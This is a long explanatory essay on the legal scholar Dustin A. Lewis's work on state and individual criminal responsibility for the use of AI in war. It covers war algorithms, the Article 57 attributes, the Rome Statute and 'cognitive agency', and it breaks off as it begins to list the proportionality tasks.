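# Dustin A. Lewis on accountability and responsibility for the use of AI in war

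## War algorithms and the three routes to accountability proposed in 2016

Dustin A. Lewis is a legal scholar and the Research Director of the Harvard Law School Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC), which studies the law of war and does not campaign for or against particular weapons. Since 2016, Lewis has worked, alone and with co-authors, on who is legally accountable when armed forces delegate tasks to algorithms, such as finding targets, sorting surveillance footage or deciding whom to detain. Lewis's main argument is that humans carry out legal obligations, so any use of AI in war must leave humans able to perform those obligations and to answer for breaking them. Lewis often qualifies such claims with "arguably", which is appropriate because other lawyers dispute some of them.

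### The legal background

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. It covers how the parties fight, how they treat the people they detain, and humanitarian services such as relief. It applies to wars between states and to wars in which at least one party is an organised armed group.

Some IHL rules ban particular weapons outright, including poisoned weapons, chemical weapons, and weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Where no such ban exists, the lawfulness of a weapon's use depends on general rules. Lewis (2022) sets out the main ones in *On ‘Responsible AI’ in War*. Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if they can expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation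 to the military advantage they anticipate. They must also take constant care to spare civilians and take certain precautions when they attack.

Lawyers call these primary rules, because they fix what a party has to do. A separate set of secondary rules, the law of state responsibility, settles what follows when a state breaks one of them. Lewis describes that law as resting on four concepts:

- *Attribution* is the step that treats someone's conduct as the conduct of a particular state. It is necessary because a state can act only through people.
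- *Breach* means that the conduct did not match what an obligation of that state required.
- *Circumstances precluding wrongfulness* are the recognised excuses, such as an irresistible force that made compliance impossible.
- *Consequences* are what the state then owes. It must stop the act if the act is continuing, promise not to repeat it if the circumstances call for that, and make full reparation for the injury.

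The first two come directly from Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the standard statement of this law, which also makes clear that omissions can be wrongful as well as actions. None of this depends on the tool the state used. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) restated, for current wars, that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts, including those that involve AI.

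Individual criminal responsibility, unlike state responsibility, applies to natural persons and only for international crimes, namely war crimes, genocide, crimes against humanity and aggression. These cover far fewer acts than the wrongs for which a state can be responsible. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe war crimes as a subset of IHL violations, which are in turn a subset of internationally wrongful acts. A person is tried in a national criminal court or an international one, such as the International Criminal Court, and can be imprisoned if convicted. That court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, sets requirements of intent and knowledge. A state is usually held responsible by other states, sometimes in proceedings before an international court and sometimes through private diplomatic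 exchanges.

A single strike can give rise to both state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility. Suppose an air force's image-recognition software marks a building as an arms store. An officer looks at the live video, sees a crowded market, and orders the strike anyway to kill the people inside. Because the officer acts for the state, the strike counts as the state's conduct. It breaches the rule of distinction, no excuse applies, and the state owes reparation. The order is also a war crime, for which a court can try and imprison the officer.

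In a second strike, the facts are the same except that the officer believes the software's label and skips a check that there was ample time to make. The state may still have breached its duty to take precautions, but the officer may well have committed no war crime because, as Bo and colleagues point out, failing to take precautions in attack is not in itself an international crime. Mistakes that begin with software will probably look more like this second strike than the first, which is a large part of why lawyers worry about who will be held responsible for them.

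### What counts as a war algorithm

Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh took up that worry in *War-Algorithm Accountability* (August 2016). Gabriella Blum was PILAC's faculty director and Naz Modirzadeh its director. The study is 244 pages long, but the argument takes up only about 100 of them. Much of the rest catalogues what states had said about autonomous weapons at United Nations meetings in 2015 and 2016.

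Lewis and his co-authors coined the term "war algorithm" for any algorithm that is expressed in computer code, takes effect through a "constructed system", and can play some part in an armed conflict. In an interview for Inverse's *War Algorithms Will Save Lives Unless They Kill Us All*, Lewis said they thought the concept useful for picking out technology that deserves scrutiny, but that it is not a legal or technical term of art.

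A war algorithm must be expressed in computer code, which excludes procedures that people work through by hand. A targeting checklist in a printed manual, for example, does not qualify, even though it is an algorithm in the loose sense.

The "constructed system" is the physical thing through which the code takes effect, such as a gun turret, a missile system or an uncrewed vehicle. Lewis told Inverse that it must be able both to gather information and to help make a choice that derives at least partly from the algorithm. The authors' concern was a system's capability to help make such a choice and carry it out without further human intervention. In *War algorithms and international law*, an interview for PHAP, an association of humanitarian professionals, Lewis explained that the term "constructed system" also let them avoid arguing about what counts as a robot.

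The last part of the definition concerns what an algorithm can do, whatever its designer intended. Navigation software for a civilian self-driving car would qualify if it could also steer a supply truck through a war zone. This breadth makes sense because much of the relevant technology starts out in companies and universities and has both civilian and military uses.

This makes the category of war algorithms very wide. Christopher Ford, a military professor at the US Naval War College, told Inverse that an algorithm is just a computer program and that armed forces have used them for decades. His example was the Phalanx, a shipboard gun that can engage four or five incoming missiles in half a second without an operator looking at each one. He thought the interesting questions start with machine learning. Similarly, the executive summary of "War-Algorithm Accountability", published by PILAC,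 acknowledges the long history of missile interception by algorithm but focuses mainly on systems that learn and whose "choices" humans may find hard to anticipate or unpack.

Such systems challenge four ideas that the law of war depends on: attribution, control, foreseeability and reconstructability. Control means whether a human could direct or stop what happened, and foreseeability means whether anyone could have expected the result. Reconstructability means whether people can later piece together what went into the system, how it worked, what came out and who adopted the output. The definition identifies which systems to examine, but the four ideas are a better guide to where the problems lie.

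"War-Algorithm Accountability" focuses on war algorithms rather than autonomous weapon systems, the term almost everyone else used, because that term had no settled meaning. It usually refers to a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, but states have not agreed on a single definition. In 2016 some people used it for an automated component of an existing weapon, and others for a platform that could sense, learn and launch attacks by itself. Campaigners wanted to ban these systems and their opponents wanted to regulate them under existing law, but the paper observed that the two camps had not settled what they were proposing to ban or regulate. More than two dozen states had endorsed "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without defining it. A lawyer cannot begin a general legal analysis without knowing what kind of thing it covers.

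Even a perfect definition would have been too narrow for the authors, because it would have covered only weapons. The same techniques might help to guard and transport detainees, or to deliver medical care. Lewis gave PHAP two more examples, crowd control in occupied territory and the allocation of food, water and shelter among a population in need. The technology is also modular, so engineers can move a component from one system to another. A rule that applies only to weapons might therefore not cover a component until somebody installs it in a weapon.

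That October, Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, welcomed the study in a notice also titled *War-Algorithm Accountability*. Anderson (2016) called the study "an important, original intervention" and was broadly sympathetic to its approach, but expected to disagree with some of the ways it used concepts of accountability to bridge the gap between humans and machines. Anderson did not give details of these disagreements.

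### State responsibility, criminal trials and scrutiny governance

"War-Algorithm Accountability" defined accountability as a duty to account for the exercise of power over the design, development or use of a war algorithm. Many people besides soldiers hold such power, including programmers, lawyers, industry bodies, political authorities and members of armed groups. To cover them all, the paper adapted a three-part scheme that a committee of the International Law Association had drawn up for the accountability of international organisations.

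State responsibility is one of the three routes. PILAC's summary divides it into five steps: work out what the rule requires, identify a breach, attribute the breach to a state, consider any excuse, and impose a remedy such as war reparations. The last four steps are the concepts described in the legal background. The first is added explicitly, and it takes real work when the technology is new. PILAC looked for an emerging rule of customary law (law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding) specific to autonomous weapons and found none, "at least not yet", so the general rules had to be used.

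The next route is individual responsibility for international crimes. Someone has to establish that a person committed a crime within a court's jurisdiction. The court considers any justification or excuse, and sentences the person if it convicts them.

Both of these routes apply only after something has gone wrong, and each covers only certain actors. A private-sector programmer whose careless design contributes to a bad strike, for example, is not a state, and that carelessness will seldom amount to a war crime.

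The remaining route, which the authors named *scrutiny governance*, is much looser. It takes in any form of internal or external scrutiny, monitoring or regulation of those who hold power over a war algorithm. Nobody has to be legally liable for it to operate, although what it turns up may lead to liability later. The means that the authors had in mind, here and in their conclusion, are a mixed collection:

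- A state can make its own rules of conduct for war algorithms and enforce them, at home and beyond its territory.
- States can adopt non-binding resolutions and codes of conduct.
- Independent monitors can watch what developers and armed forces do.
- Technologists can regulate themselves as a community.
- Engineers can build legal requirements into the technical design, for example by making an algorithm as easy to audit as possible.

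The last of these connects directly with the older routes, since courts and investigators can do little without evidence. Six years later, Bo and colleagues similarly argued that digital logs might help investigators trace conduct to particular people, though how far this would work in practice is not well understood.

In their conclusion, which PILAC published separately, the authors suggested that scrutiny governance, the less conventional route, might be among the most immediate ways to regulate war algorithms, at least for now and alongside the traditional means. Part of their reasoning concerned enforcement, which even an adequate rule may lack. States had recently failed to build enough political support for a new forum on compliance with IHL, and the authors took this as a sign, at a minimum, that states had little will to open their own conduct to view.

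The other part concerned criminal law's focus on the individual. The judges at Nuremberg held that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". This principle is hard to apply when many people and several learning systems each contribute a little to an outcome. The authors also cited the researcher M. C. Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the related danger that, when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame regardless of how much they could control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

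The difficulty with distributed systems counts against criminal trials, but much less against state responsibility, where it may be enough that the people involved all acted for the same state. The enforcement argument does apply to state responsibility, but it also applies to some of the alternatives, because a government that will not support a compliance forum may not want to write strict rules for its own algorithms. "War-Algorithm Accountability" acknowledges some of these limits. It notes that ideological or commercial interests drive many informal initiatives, and it still calls state and individual responsibility vital, though "relatively rare" in practice.

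### The case against looking only at weapons

In December 2016, a few months after the study appeared, states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular arms. The study had found this subject too narrow. The following June, in *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic-Warfare Team*, published on the legal website Lawfare, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2017) argued that a focus on weapons was "too constrictive" for what was coming, whether or not the GGE succeeded.

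Their evidence was a unit that the US Department of Defense had created that April, the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, which was awaiting a transfer of $70 million from Congress. Its first assignment was to field software that would reduce the workload of analysts who watched drone video from Iraq and Syria. In three 90-day phases, the team would organise data labelling and develop or acquire algorithms, then identify the computing resources it needed, and finally integrate the results into existing intelligence projects.

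The video labelling was reportedly done in the setting of a war against the Islamic State, where a label on a figure in the footage may bear on whether the person is a combatant, a civilian, a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting, or a medic. Under IHL, that status largely determines whether anyone may lawfully attack the person. A label might also feed into a judgment of "hostile intent", which matters under US rules on when troops may open fire.

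Lewis and colleagues doubted that anyone could yet say whether algorithms would be able to make the evaluative judgments that IHL contains, such as presuming that a person is a civilian in case of doubt or deciding whether expected civilian harm would be "excessive". They granted that human analysts find these judgments hard too. But armed forces can train an analyst beforehand and hold the analyst to account afterwards, and in 2017 it was unclear what either would mean for a war algorithm. Software that labels video is not a weapon on any ordinary definition, so a forum that dealt only with weapons could finish its work without answering that question.

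## What a use of AI must allow if responsibility is to apply

The GGE met in 2017, 2018 and 2019 without agreeing on whether a new legal rule was needed. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of lethal autonomous weapons (selecting and attacking targets). Other states thought existing IHL was sufficient. Some of them, including the United States, added that the technology might be more precise and so protect civilians better.

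In *International Legal Regulation of the Employment of Artificial-Intelligence-Related Technologies in Armed Conflict*, an article in the *Moscow Journal of International Law*, Lewis (2020) suggested a way to make progress while that dispute continued. The method is to take a concept that legal responsibility depends on, such as attribution or breach, and work out what must be true of a use of AI before anyone can apply that concept to it. Lewis calls each result a "specific attribute". States can then check a planned use against these attributes before they buy or field the system.

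Establishing attribution requires a use of AI to have only one attribute. If two allied states jointly use software that ranks targets, for example, it must arguably be possible to attribute that conduct to each of them. Establishing breach requires far more attributes, because hundreds of obligations may apply in a war and each has its own list. Lewis derives six from the rule of distinction, for example. People must be able to identify civilians, combatants, civilian objects and military objectives, distinguish those that are protected from those that may be targeted, and direct operations only against military objectives.

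Lewis expected supporters of a new treaty to object that this only spells out existing obligations. Lewis replied that it is disputed whether their proposals say in enough detail what a new rule would require, and that a full list of what the law already demands would help both sides see whether anything is missing. Lewis also conceded that international law covers the responsibility of armed groups less thoroughly than that of states, but argued that the lists could apply to armed groups with adjustments, since IHL binds all parties to a conflict equally.

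### A targeting model tested against Article 57

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lewis extracts ten attributes from this provision and says they may arguably apply when machine learning helps to identify targets.

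Suppose that an air force uses a model to search drone images and intercepted radio signals, and the model marks a riverside warehouse as an ammunition depot. A commander approves a strike and an aircraft takes off. For this strike, the ten attributes come to the following:

- *Cancellability and suspensibility.* Someone can call the aircraft back for good, or hold it off while people check.
- *Discernibility of whether the target is a military objective.* Someone can find out whether the warehouse really holds ammunition. A confidence score of 90 per cent does not settle this if nobody can look at the images behind it.
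- *Discernibility of special protection.* Someone can tell whether, say, medics have turned part of the building into a field hospital.
- *Discernibility of civilian deaths, of civilian injuries, of damage to civilian objects, and of any combination of these.* These are four separate attributes. A model trained only to recognise depots provides none of them, so the information about night-shift workers and the flats next door has to come from elsewhere.
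- *Discernibility of the military advantage.* Someone can say what destroying the depot would achieve, such as leaving nearby enemy guns short of shells.
- *Capability to evaluate excessiveness.* Someone can weigh the expected harm against that advantage.

The attributes belong to the use as a whole, not to the model. The model need not detect civilians if people watching live video can see them and have time to act. Use of the same software could therefore have the attributes in one headquarters but lack them in another, where a commander has ten seconds for each target and sees only the score. Lewis does not settle how far software may help with the eight attributes that involve judgment, and calls this "a key area that warrants attention". The other two, cancellability and suspensibility, are largely matters of engineering and communications.

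Lewis requires these attributes only "where relevant", and the qualification is necessary. Nobody can recall an artillery shell in flight, but that does not make artillery unlawful. Cancellability must mean something like being able to stop an attack for as long as the weapon permits. This matters more for a munition that circles for an hour before it selects a target, because operators can learn a lot in that hour but cannot act on it if the enemy has jammed the radio link.

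Two more attributes follow from the consequences of a breach. A state must stop a continuing wrongful act, so someone has to be able to tell that an initial breach occurred and whether later uses continue it. For example, if a model has mistaken bakery lorries for ammunition trucks for a week, someone must be able to notice the pattern. Lewis thinks this arguably presupposes scrutiny from outside the armed force.

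### Reconstructability and the review of new weapons

Lewis treats the ability to reconstruct a use of AI, which the 2016 study had already raised, as necessary for establishing attribution, breach and consequences. To piece together what happened at the warehouse, investigators would need the images and radio intercepts, the version of the model and its settings, any other software it relied on, the score it produced, and the name of the officer who acted on that score. As a guidepost, Lewis suggests asking whether a court could examine the use.

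Lewis had included reconstructability in an earlier post about legal reviews of weapons, published on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019). Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) examines whether the duty also exists in customary law, which would matter for states that never joined the protocol.

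The post lists 16 elements that reviewers might consider. Some concern people, such as whether human intent and knowledge are preserved when the system is used. Others concern the software, such as whether it relies on proxies for legally relevant characteristics (for instance, treating someone as a fighter because they carry a radio) and whether anyone can monitor it in operation. Lewis also warned against "normative inversion", in which a system operates as though everyone were a lawful target, although the law presumes people are civilians.

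In the ICRC post, Lewis took no position on whether international law already obliges states to consider any of the 16 attributes. The 2020 article goes further, stating that the attributes "may arguably" be legally necessary. It also extends reconstructability, which the post had applied to the period during and after a use, to the period before it. This makes practical sense because an armed force has to arrange its record-keeping in advance. Even good logs will not be enough if the supplier replaces the model every week and keeps no old copies, since nobody could rerun the version that marked the warehouse. HLS PILAC (2026) reported that in April 2026 Lewis joined an ICRC expert exchange in Kyiv that considered how legal reviews can remain effective when developers update systems continually.

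### War crimes under the Rome Statute

Lewis applies the same method to individual criminal responsibility. Drawing on the Rome Statute, he provisionally lists five concepts: attribution, prohibited conduct, mental elements, modes of responsibility and penalties.

Attribution here means attribution to a natural person, because the International Criminal Court (ICC) can try nobody else. For prohibited conduct, one has to turn the material elements of each war crime, the outward facts a prosecutor must prove, into attributes. Lewis's example is the crime of attacking undefended towns, villages, dwellings or buildings that are not military objectives. "Undefended" means that the enemy could occupy the place without resistance. This crime yields seven attributes. Someone must be able to recognise each of the four kinds of place, tell whether it is open to occupation, discern its military status,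 and evaluate whether it is a military objective.

Article 8(1) of the ICC's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (2021) gives the court jurisdiction over war crimes "in particular" when they form part of a plan or policy, or of the large-scale commission of such crimes. Lewis mistakenly treats this as a requirement for conduct to be a war crime under the statute. The words "in particular" signal a priority and do not exclude an isolated crime, so a single strike based on one bad AI recommendation could come before the court.

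The mental elements are probably the hardest to satisfy. Under Article 30, unless the statute provides otherwise, a person is criminally responsible only if the material elements were committed with intent and knowledge. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it, and they intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. People have knowledge if they are aware of an existing circumstance, or aware that a consequence will follow in the same ordinary way. Lewis infers that a use of AI may arguably have to leave a human able to have this intent and knowledge.

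The case of Jean-Pierre Bemba raised the question of how much a person must foresee. Prosecutors accused Bemba of crimes that troops under Bemba's command had committed in the Central African Republic. In the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), three pre-trial judges read the words "will occur" in Article 30 as requiring virtual certainty. They held that recklessness, in the sense of foreseeing that a result is merely possible and going ahead, is not enough. They reasoned that the drafters could have written "may occur" if they had wanted to include recklessness.

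A commander might know that one in ten of the buildings the model recommends striking is civilian. When approving one strike, the commander foresees a 10 per cent chance of hitting civilians' property, which is far from virtual certainty. If the errors are independent, a commander who approves 100 strikes without any checks can be more than 99.9 per cent sure that at least one will hit civilians' property. The judges in Bemba's case did not have to decide whether near-certainty about a series is enough to convict someone for one strike within it. They noted that the statute sets a lower standard, "should have known", for military commanders, though this standard concerns crimes committed by the forces under them.

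Modes of responsibility are the ways a person can take part in a crime, such as committing, ordering or assisting it. Lewis infers that a use of AI may arguably have to let a court tell whether somebody aided, abetted or otherwise assisted a crime. That could be difficult if a dozen engineers and analysts shaped the AI's recommendation. The most obvious requirements come from penalties: it must be possible to imprison or fine a natural person, or to seize the proceeds of the crime.

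### Does a missing attribute rule out responsibility?

Lewis infers from these lists that if a use of AI lacks even one relevant attribute, nobody can apply responsibility to it, and it may be impermissible for that reason. He qualifies different parts of this claim in different passages. Under Article 57, a missing attribute "would preclude" responsibility and the use "may arguably" be impermissible. In the passage on undefended places, a missing attribute "may arguably preclude" criminal responsibility and the use "would be impermissible".

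Much of this inference seems wrong for state responsibility. Suppose a state fields a drone that attacks anyone carrying a long object and cannot tell a rifle from a spade, and the drone kills farmers. The deployment is the state's conduct because its armed forces chose it. They also breached the law by attacking with no means of distinguishing civilians from combatants. Under the International Law Commission's articles, attribution and breach are enough to make the state responsible, unless it has a recognised excuse. In this case, the missing attribute is the main evidence that the state is responsible.

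The state also could not easily plead that the software made a mistake. In their *Introduction* to a 2023 special issue of the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*, Gaeta and Bo point out that error is not among the circumstances precluding wrongfulness. They also note that IHL separately prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Abhimanyu Jain, a contributor to the issue, argues that an honest and reasonable mistake in targeting does not violate the ban on attacking civilians. Gaeta and Bo are not fully convinced. Even on Jain's view, a state that knew its drone could not recognise a spade would struggle to call the mistake reasonable.

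The inference is stronger for attributability and reconstructability. If three allies fed data into one strike and none of them kept records, a state may be legally responsible, but no court can apply that responsibility because nobody can show which state it is. This may be all Lewis means by saying that the "application" of responsibility is precluded, but the claim then covers only the attributes that concern evidence, not those that concern compliance.

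A missing attribute can also matter in a criminal trial, because an officer who could not have known the relevant facts will often lack the mental element of the crime. Bo's contribution to the special issue, as Gaeta and Bo summarise it, concerns people who fail to halt an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon. Such a person may commit a crime by omission, but prosecutors can make the fullest use of that doctrine only if humans can supervise the attack, intervene and stop it, so cancellability is important here. An acquittal would still not change the state's responsibility, since Article 25(4), as set out in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, preserves it whatever happens to individuals.

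Even if nobody can be held responsible for a use of AI, it also does not follow that the use is forbidden. That conclusion requires a rule against uses that escape responsibility, and Lewis does not identify a binding one. The closest candidates in the article are guiding principles from the GGE, under which humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons and states must ensure accountability in accordance with international law. The inference is weakest for criminal responsibility, because much conduct in war is neither a crime nor otherwise unlawful. Usually the same conclusion can be reached more directly. If attackers know in advance that they could not stop a strike when Article 57 required it, the objection is that they could not comply with Article 57. The lists are therefore more convincing as a test of whether an armed force can comply with the law than as a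 test of whether responsibility exists.

### Preconditions for three groups of people

Lewis's chapter "On 'Responsible AI' in War", in the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), fits that reading better. In it, Lewis replaces attributes of a use with preconditions, mostly things people need to be able to do. Lewis also defines respect for international law as both observing it and helping ensure that responsibility follows when someone breaks it. The absence of a precondition "may be preclusive" of an element of that respect, which is a weaker claim than that it precludes responsibility.

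| Group | What its members arguably need to do |
|---|---|
| People acting for the state or international organisation that uses the AI, such as engineers, operators, commanders and legal advisers (eight preconditions) | Exercise and implement the law themselves; understand the tool's performance and effects well enough; identify the applicable law; assess legality beforehand; impose the limits the law requires, before and during use; assess legality afterwards; assess responsibility for any violation; help responsibility to take effect |
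| Outsiders, such as another state's lawyers or the judges of an international court (six) | Exercise and implement the law themselves; detect the conduct; attribute it; identify the applicable law; assess possible violations; help responsibility to take effect |
| People at the ICC, such as prosecutors, defence counsel and judges (five) | Exercise and implement the law themselves; detect the conduct; decide whether the court has jurisdiction; adjudicate criminal responsibility; help responsibility to take effect, including penalties |

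Each list begins with Lewis's premise that only humans can exercise and implement international law. The list for people acting for the state is the most demanding because it covers a use of AI from planning to aftermath. If circumstances change materially partway through, for instance because the supplier updates the warehouse model or the enemy starts to disguise its depots, the people acting for the state arguably have to reconsider the limits they set. The last precondition on their list may be the least realistic, since it requires officials to help impose consequences on their own state.

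Outsiders face a different obstacle, which Lewis calls a "double black box" because military secrecy surrounds technology that is already opaque. Armed forces rarely disclose how they configure their sensors, data and algorithms, and tend at most to repeat that their people strictly respect the rules. Outsiders therefore cannot easily learn which proxies a system uses to identify who is taking a direct part in hostilities, or when there are "imperative reasons of security" that can justify detention. Lewis mentions reports that Israeli authorities filtered social-media data to anticipate attacks by Palestinians, leading to more than 200 arrests. Outsiders could not clearly tell whether the technology counted as AI.

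A model that its own operators understand perfectly can remain classified, so better technical explanations would not solve this problem by themselves. But the problem is more serious for some rules than for others. If Gaeta and Bo are right that an honest error does not excuse an attack on civilians, outsiders may be able to establish a breach from the crater, the victims and the weapon fragments. Proportionality and precautions are harder to assess because they depend on what the attackers expected and what they could have checked, which outsiders cannot see.

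When secrecy prevents a legal finding, outsiders can still demand an explanation. Lewis (2023), in *War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, separates three terms that often run together in debates about an alleged "accountability gap":

- *Responsibility* covers both a state's responsibility for a wrongful act and an individual's criminal responsibility.
- *Liability*, for which Lewis outlines three concepts that may apply to states, is a word that international lawyers often use for a duty to compensate for harm even when nobody acted wrongfully.
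- *Accountability* involves an explanation of the conduct, with political, legal, social or other consequences if the explanation is missing or insufficient.

In 2016 Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh treated accountability as the general category and placed state and individual responsibility within it. *War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* instead describes accountability as "at least, legally adjacent" to those two forms of responsibility. This narrower sense is useful against the double black box because outsiders can act without first proving a breach. If a government answers questions about the warehouse only by saying that its forces respect the law, it has not explained the strike, and other states, legislators or voters can impose consequences for that.

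## Why Lewis holds that only humans can carry out the law's obligations

Lewis had already stated the premise that only humans exercise and implement international law a year before the 2022 chapter, in almost the same words, in a chapter on cyber operations for Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). Both chapters cite a Swiss government working paper and the US military's law-of-war manual in support. Both also soften the premise in their conclusions, where Lewis calls humans the "at least primary" agents of the law.

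Lewis set out the full argument in January 2025 in *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (Lewis and Sweeney 2025), written with Hannah Sweeney, then a graduate researcher at PILAC. The paper sets aside war crimes, which had taken up much of the debate, and asks what a state's own IHL obligations require of the people who act for it. It claims that, arguably, only natural persons can administer the performance of those obligations and that, arguably, they must exercise what Lewis and Sweeney call cognitive agency in doing so. Lewis and Sweeney present both claims as a description of existing law and not as a new policy, so the claims are correct only if existing law supports them.

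### Administering an obligation and executing a task

The argument depends on what "administer" means. Executing a cognitive task means doing part of the thinking an obligation requires, such as counting the people in a building. Administering the obligation means taking charge of performing it on the state's behalf, which includes making sure that somebody or something does each task well enough. Lewis and Sweeney reserve administering for humans, but leave open whether software may execute some of the tasks.

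The Third Geneva Convention, for example, requires adequately heated quarters for prisoners of war. A thermostat can measure the temperature and switch on the boiler, but someone in charge of the camp still has to know that the prisoners are entitled to heating, choose the setting and notice if they are cold. Using a thermostat does not transfer the state's duty to it, and on Lewis and Sweeney's account the same is true of a targeting model, however much more it can do.

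Lewis and Sweeney hold that only humans can carry out the law's obligations, mainly because states act only through people. A state gives people such as ministers and commanders legal capacity, the power to act for it in law. Lewis and Sweeney know of no rule in the law of armed conflict that recognises such a capacity in an artificial agent. They add that when states laid the foundations of this law, only people could act for them. The International Law Commission's commentary makes a similar point, quoting a 1923 opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice that states act only "by and through their agents and representatives".

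Lewis and Sweeney reason that if only people have legal capacity, a state cannot perform an obligation by relying solely on an AI system whose behaviour cannot also be ascribed to a person with that capacity. They warn that a responsibility gap might otherwise open, but that depends on whether attribution to the state can fail.

They also collect statements from governments:

- The US manual holds that "it is persons who must comply with the law of war".
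- Ten states, including Australia, Japan, Poland and the United States, wrote in a 2024 working paper that "IHL imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not machines".
- The United Kingdom told the GGE in 2019 that "legal accountability will always devolve to a human being".

Brazil, Russia, Pakistan and Japan have made related statements, even though they have disagreed about whether autonomous weapons need a new treaty.

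The statements do not all support the same conclusion. The British one concerns who answers for a violation, and the ten-state paper concerns who owes the duty. A state could owe a duty and answer for breaking it even if machines did nearly all the work of performing it. The US manual comes closer to Lewis's premise, because it says who must comply. The Swiss paper from 2016 comes closest. It says that the drafters of the Geneva Conventions and their 1977 protocols had in mind "States and individual humans as agents for the exercise and implementation" of the rules, and Lewis's wording of the premise closely follows this sentence. But the sentence describes what the drafters assumed, and people can assume something without meaning to forbid the alternative. The historical argument has the same weakness.

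### Better machines and silent states

Lewis and Sweeney consider two objections. One is that there is too little evidence for the premise. The other is that the premise may once have been right but is now outdated, because artificial agents might be able to perform some or all of the cognitive tasks, and perhaps do some of them better than people.

Lewis and Sweeney reply that the argument from better machines rests on confusing executing a task with administering an obligation. Counting civilians more accurately than any analyst does not give a model the state's authority to decide on an attack. This answer is good as long as people keep some of the important tasks, but it is less convincing for a system that could do all of them, including the weighing and the final decision. The human administrator would have little left to do except switch it on and check the results. They would still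 need to show that the law requires a human in that role, which brings back the question of evidence.

Lewis looked for evidence against this view and found none. The search relied mainly on English sources, though research assistants also searched in French, Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Lewis found no state that had expressly said artificial agents can administer obligations under international humanitarian law. Outside the law of war, legal systems had given special status to companies, rivers and animals, and an Argentine court had treated a puma as a subject of rights in 2022. Lewis found no legal proceeding that had done the same for AI. The US agencies Lewis cites treated landlords, lenders and employers as answerable for decisions they made with algorithms.

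Lewis and Sweeney accept that a lack of contrary evidence is not implied acceptance of their premise. They argue only that the status quo may hold until there is enough evidence that states are deliberately trying to change it.

This is a modest claim, but states' silence does little to support it. International lawyers usually treat a state's silence as acceptance only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. If no government has proposed letting a machine administer an obligation, as the search suggests, other governments have had nothing to object to. Their silence does show that nobody has changed the law, but that supports the premise only if the law already reserved the role for humans, which is the point in dispute.

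Treaty wording is better evidence. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses certain precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Lewis and Sweeney read this as directing part of the proportionality rule to a particular set of natural persons. Such wording supports the premise for the rules that contain it but does not establish that the premise holds for every obligation in IHL.

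### What cognitive agency requires

A requirement that only humans administer an obligation could still let a commander sign whatever the software produced without thinking about it. The claim about cognitive agency is meant to exclude this. Lewis and Sweeney define cognitive agency as "a conscientious and intentional operation of mind" by one or more people with legal capacity to act for the state, through which they ensure that the obligation's cognitive tasks are done.

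*Conscientious* means that these people are aware of the obligation when they act. *Intentional* means that they intend to perform it in good faith, including its cognitive tasks. They do not have to do every task themselves, but they must ensure that each one is done to a sufficient standard, whether by a person alone, by a person using AI or, if the law permits, by AI.

A commander who weighs civilian harm against military advantage is therefore performing an obligation of the state, but a civilian who thinks hard about whether to flee a city is not. Lewis and Sweeney say that a commander who simply approves an AI recommendation without assessing it would arguably not be exercising cognitive agency. They also accept that people might sometimes be obliged to use AI, for instance when a well-tested system gives fuller and more accurate information about where civilians are.

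The authors concede that cognitive agency is not a recognised legal term and does not appear in legal doctrine as a condition for performing IHL obligations. "Agency" is also difficult to translate. Russian, for example, has no single equivalent and might need a phrase for independent action, decision-making or active legal capacity, depending on the context. But the authors maintain that "cognitive agency" is a new name for something the law already presupposes.

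The paper asserts that every IHL obligation demands cognitive tasks and an operation of mind. This is plausible for rules that require an assessment, such as proportionality, but harder to accept for flat prohibitions. For example, an army that owns no poisoned weapons has not broken the ban on them, even if its commanders have never heard of it. Lewis and Sweeney say, however, that what suffices for cognitive agency depends on the rule, so some prohibitions may require very little of it.

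Cognitive agency also differs from the mental element of a crime, because it is part of performing a state's obligation rather than proving a person's guilt. An officer who approves a strike without reading the file exercises no cognitive agency. This may contribute to a breach by the state, but the officer may lack the intent and knowledge needed for a conviction. Conversely, an officer who knowingly attacks a building full of civilians in order to kill them has the intent, but is not trying to perform any obligation in good faith.

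Some obligations also require moral judgment. Lewis and Sweeney considered treating such judgment as a separate "moral agency" that the law reserves for humans, but chose to include it in cognitive agency. When a commander decides whether civilian harm would be excessive, establishing the facts and making the value judgment are parts of the same exercise.

### The proportionality rule as a list of tasks

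Applying the idea requires breaking each obligation down into its cognitive tasks, as Lewis and Sweeney do for the rule of proportionality. International criminal tribunals have asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, and in some military manuals commanders are told to obtain the best possible intelligence first.

The paper lists eight tasks. For the strike on the riverside warehouse, the suspected ammunition depot, they might look like this:

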